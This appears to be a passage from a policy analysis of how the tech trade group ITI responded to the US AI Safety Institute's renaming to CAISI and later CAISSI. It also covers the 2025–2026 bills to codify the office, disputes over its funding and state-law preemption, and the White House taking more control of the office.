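Oxman repeated ITI's request on state AI laws, urging Trump and Congress to set a national standard that pre-empts them, according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'*. ITI also welcomed Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act, which would let companies seek relief from federal rules while they try out AI products, and thanked him in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*. Cruz, who had opposed the institute in 2024, now chaired that committee,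 and his support would matter to any new attempt to authorize the office.

Other groups defended NIST more directly. On 10 March, with the agency facing possible staff cuts, eight organizations wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. They included ARI, the Center for AI Policy, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation and the trade associations SIIA, CCIA and TechNet. In the letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), they reminded Lutnick that NIST's AI work had begun in Trump's first term and warned that downsizing the agency would weaken the American AI industry. They also accepted that NIST should shift its priorities towards security and economic growth.

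The eight did not name the AI Safety Institute. They may have wanted to give Lutnick a way to keep its work while dropping a name associated with Biden, which is roughly what Lutnick did in June.

ITI did not sign. It may still have agreed, since trade associations often make their case privately and ITI had worked with several of these groups the year before. ITI also did not sign a 15 May letter to Senate appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2025), which repeated the 2024 request for an extra $47.7 million for NIST's AI work. The letter had 24 signatories, including Anthropic but no technology trade association, while the 2024 version, which ITI signed, had 88. The signatories explained that Congress had carried NIST's 10 percent budget cut over into fiscal 2025, and that Trump's outline budget for 2026 did not mention the agency's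 AI work.

### What ITI said about the new name

When Lutnick announced the new name, CAISI, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). This criticism doesn't fit the AI Safety Institute well, because the institute never had the power to limit anyone.

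Like the institute, CAISI would write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangerous abilities. The department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The bigger change was a focus on foreign rivals. CAISI would compare American and adversary systems, track the spread of foreign AI and look for "backdoors" in it. The institute had chaired an international network of similar bodies, but CAISI was to resist foreign regulation of American technology and help secure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

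Lang, responding for ITI, said the continued emphasis on voluntary testing and evaluation would promote American innovation and protect national security. Lang also encouraged the administration to work with Congress so that CAISI and NIST would have the "necessary resources to help America win the global AI race", according to CIO Dive.

Most of Lang's arguments repeated those ITI had made publicly in October 2024 about testing, national security, resources and competition with other countries. Lang did not repeat the call for a permanent law, and an ordinary spending bill would have satisfied Lang's request. Lang also did not mention trust or safety, or defend the institute against Lutnick's criticism, although ITI had called the institute "critical" to innovation a year earlier.

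ITI probably saw little to gain from arguing. The voluntary testing it supported had survived, and its members had to deal with the new administration. Money was also a pressing problem, because NIST faced proposed budget cuts and was losing important staff. ITI's brief response to the new name is not enough to show that it had given up on a law.

BSA was more guarded. Its policy chief, Aaron Cooper, recalled that the group had helped NIST develop early AI practices, and said he looked forward to "learning more about the details" of CAISI's work. ARI, ITI's partner in 2024, went furthest. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission" and told lawmakers to make sure that CAISI had "sufficient resources and authority", MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. "Authority" could have meant a founding law, new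 powers or both.

### ITI asks for a law again

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It asked for early government access to AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Nine days later, Flynn told the Senate Banking Committee that the order was a "constructive, pro-innovation step". Flynn said new models could find and repair software flaws at extraordinary speed, so developers and the government needed to coordinate before attackers caught up.

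Flynn asked Congress to build on the order by codifying CAISI and increasing its funding. In its 2024 letters, ITI had argued for the law by citing business adoption, national security and foreign competition. Now its main concern was cybersecurity, and the law would support one of Trump's policies. That may have made the request easier for Republicans to accept.

The request took up one sentence of a twelve-page testimony. Flynn supported five bills to strengthen the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, and a $215 million increase in its budget. For CAISI, Flynn named no bill and no amount, although House members had released a draft containing both a week earlier. Much of the difference is due to the audience, because the Banking Committee oversees export controls but not NIST. The testimony shows that ITI still wanted a law, but it is poor evidence of how hard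 it was pushing for one.

### Three attempts at a law

In February 2026, Senators Young and Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act with CAISI in place of the AI Safety Institute. Young had offered in 2024 to change the office's name. According to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), the new version reflects Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding". Under the bill, CAISI would develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and ways of documenting AI systems. The bill would also create prize competitions, including one for better ways to detect fentanyl, and set up test facilities with the national laboratories.

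Five organizations, including ARI and SIIA, praised the bill in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a sheet of supportive quotes published by Senator Todd Young's office. ITI was not one of them, but it had endorsed the 2024 version and has given no public sign of changing its position. The Senate does not appear to have acted on the new bill as of early December 2026.

The second attempt was much larger. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a nearly 270-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would codify CAISI and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times what Congress had appropriated for 2026. It would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). States could still regulate deployed models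 and apply general laws to AI.

The draft offered ITI a law establishing CAISI, more money for the center and at least temporary relief from some state laws. But it would also make CAISI look more like a regulator. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, one section would move CAISI out of NIST, though not out of the Commerce Department, and have it license private organizations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents to the government and use a licensed auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The institute that ITI supported in 2024 would have had no such role, and ITI had questioned mandatory reporting under Biden.

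Oxman thanked Obernolte and Trahan on the day they released the draft, according to Targeted News Service. Such thanks are routine and do not show that ITI supported the licensing plan. BSA called the draft "a credible and substantive effort" and welcomed the proposals to strengthen CAISI, but described the draft as the start of a conversation.

Combining the requests made the office's future depend partly on the argument over state laws. Obernolte and Trahan wanted comments before introducing the bill (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). By July, Transformer reported, the draft's limits on state laws were too broad for most Democrats and had "all but killed" its chances in that Congress. The sponsors tried to pass its parts separately. On 23 July, House members introduced a stand-alone bill on audits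 and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

The argument over state laws continued in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described a fight that technology companies had already lost in the Senate and in Connecticut. Obernolte and Trahan do not appear to have formally introduced their full draft.

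The third attempt, Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, left state laws alone. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would keep the office in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, retaining the initials CAISI.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) came closest to what ITI had asked for in 2024. Under its June text, developers could sign voluntary agreements to have their models tested for national security risks, and the director would have to consult AI developers before publishing any standard. As in the 2024 House bill, governments could not use information a company shared to regulate that company, the office would gain no enforcement power, and the law would expire, this time after five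 years.

The main disagreement was over the $20 million a year the bill would authorize. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure and promised to work on it later. Transformer attributed the limit to a House rule that stops bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

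Even $20 million would not be a large increase over CAISI's 2026 funding, which Transformer put at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and a $5 million loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's AI Security Institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Flynn's general request for more funding is consistent with either $20 million or $100 million.

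ITI does not appear to have commented publicly on the AI Security and Innovation Act, and the full House does not appear to have voted on it. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will expire.

### The White House takes more control

While the bills were pending, the administration changed how CAISI worked. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May, the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the reported ban (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

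CAISI also had little influence over the government's most forceful action on AI that summer, and nobody in government was legally required to listen to the center. The Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested one of them a few days earlier, but Transformer concluded that the results had little effect on the decision, which the president's advisers and business leaders shaped.

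The office then became CAISSI as part of the change in terminology that Trump ordered on 29 September. Trump argued that the word "artificial" did not describe the technology accurately (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Some experts considered the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). All three attempts at a law now used the office's former name.

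Two weeks later, the administration was reported to be planning to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, both of whom Budd had written to. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

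*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) gave a slightly different account on 8 November. Two anonymous former officials said that the White House arrangement was informal. CAISI had no permanent director because Burns's successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

Critics feared that political staff might alter or suppress unwelcome test results. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the office more attention and money. Both could happen. An official who reports to the White House can warn the president sooner about a dangerous model, but the public would have more trouble finding out whether the president ignored the warning.

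Transformer argued that codifying the office would help protect it from political influence. The House Science Committee's bill would do this only in part. It would write the office's name and its place in NIST into law, require an annual report to Congress, and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director would also be entitled to join interagency discussions of AI policy at the White House, which might have given CAISI more say over Mythos and Fable.

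But the bill would not have prevented much of what happened in 2026. Publishing test results would be optional. The Commerce Department would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term, and the bill would not stop officials from working at the White House. Congress would have to add stronger protections if it wanted the office to be independent as well as permanent.

ITI does not appear to have commented publicly on the change to CAISSI or the planned move. On 7 December, ITI (2026) published a proposal for a federal frontier AI safety framework, addressed to the Congress that takes office in January. It called for a "unified regulatory approach" to frontier AI.
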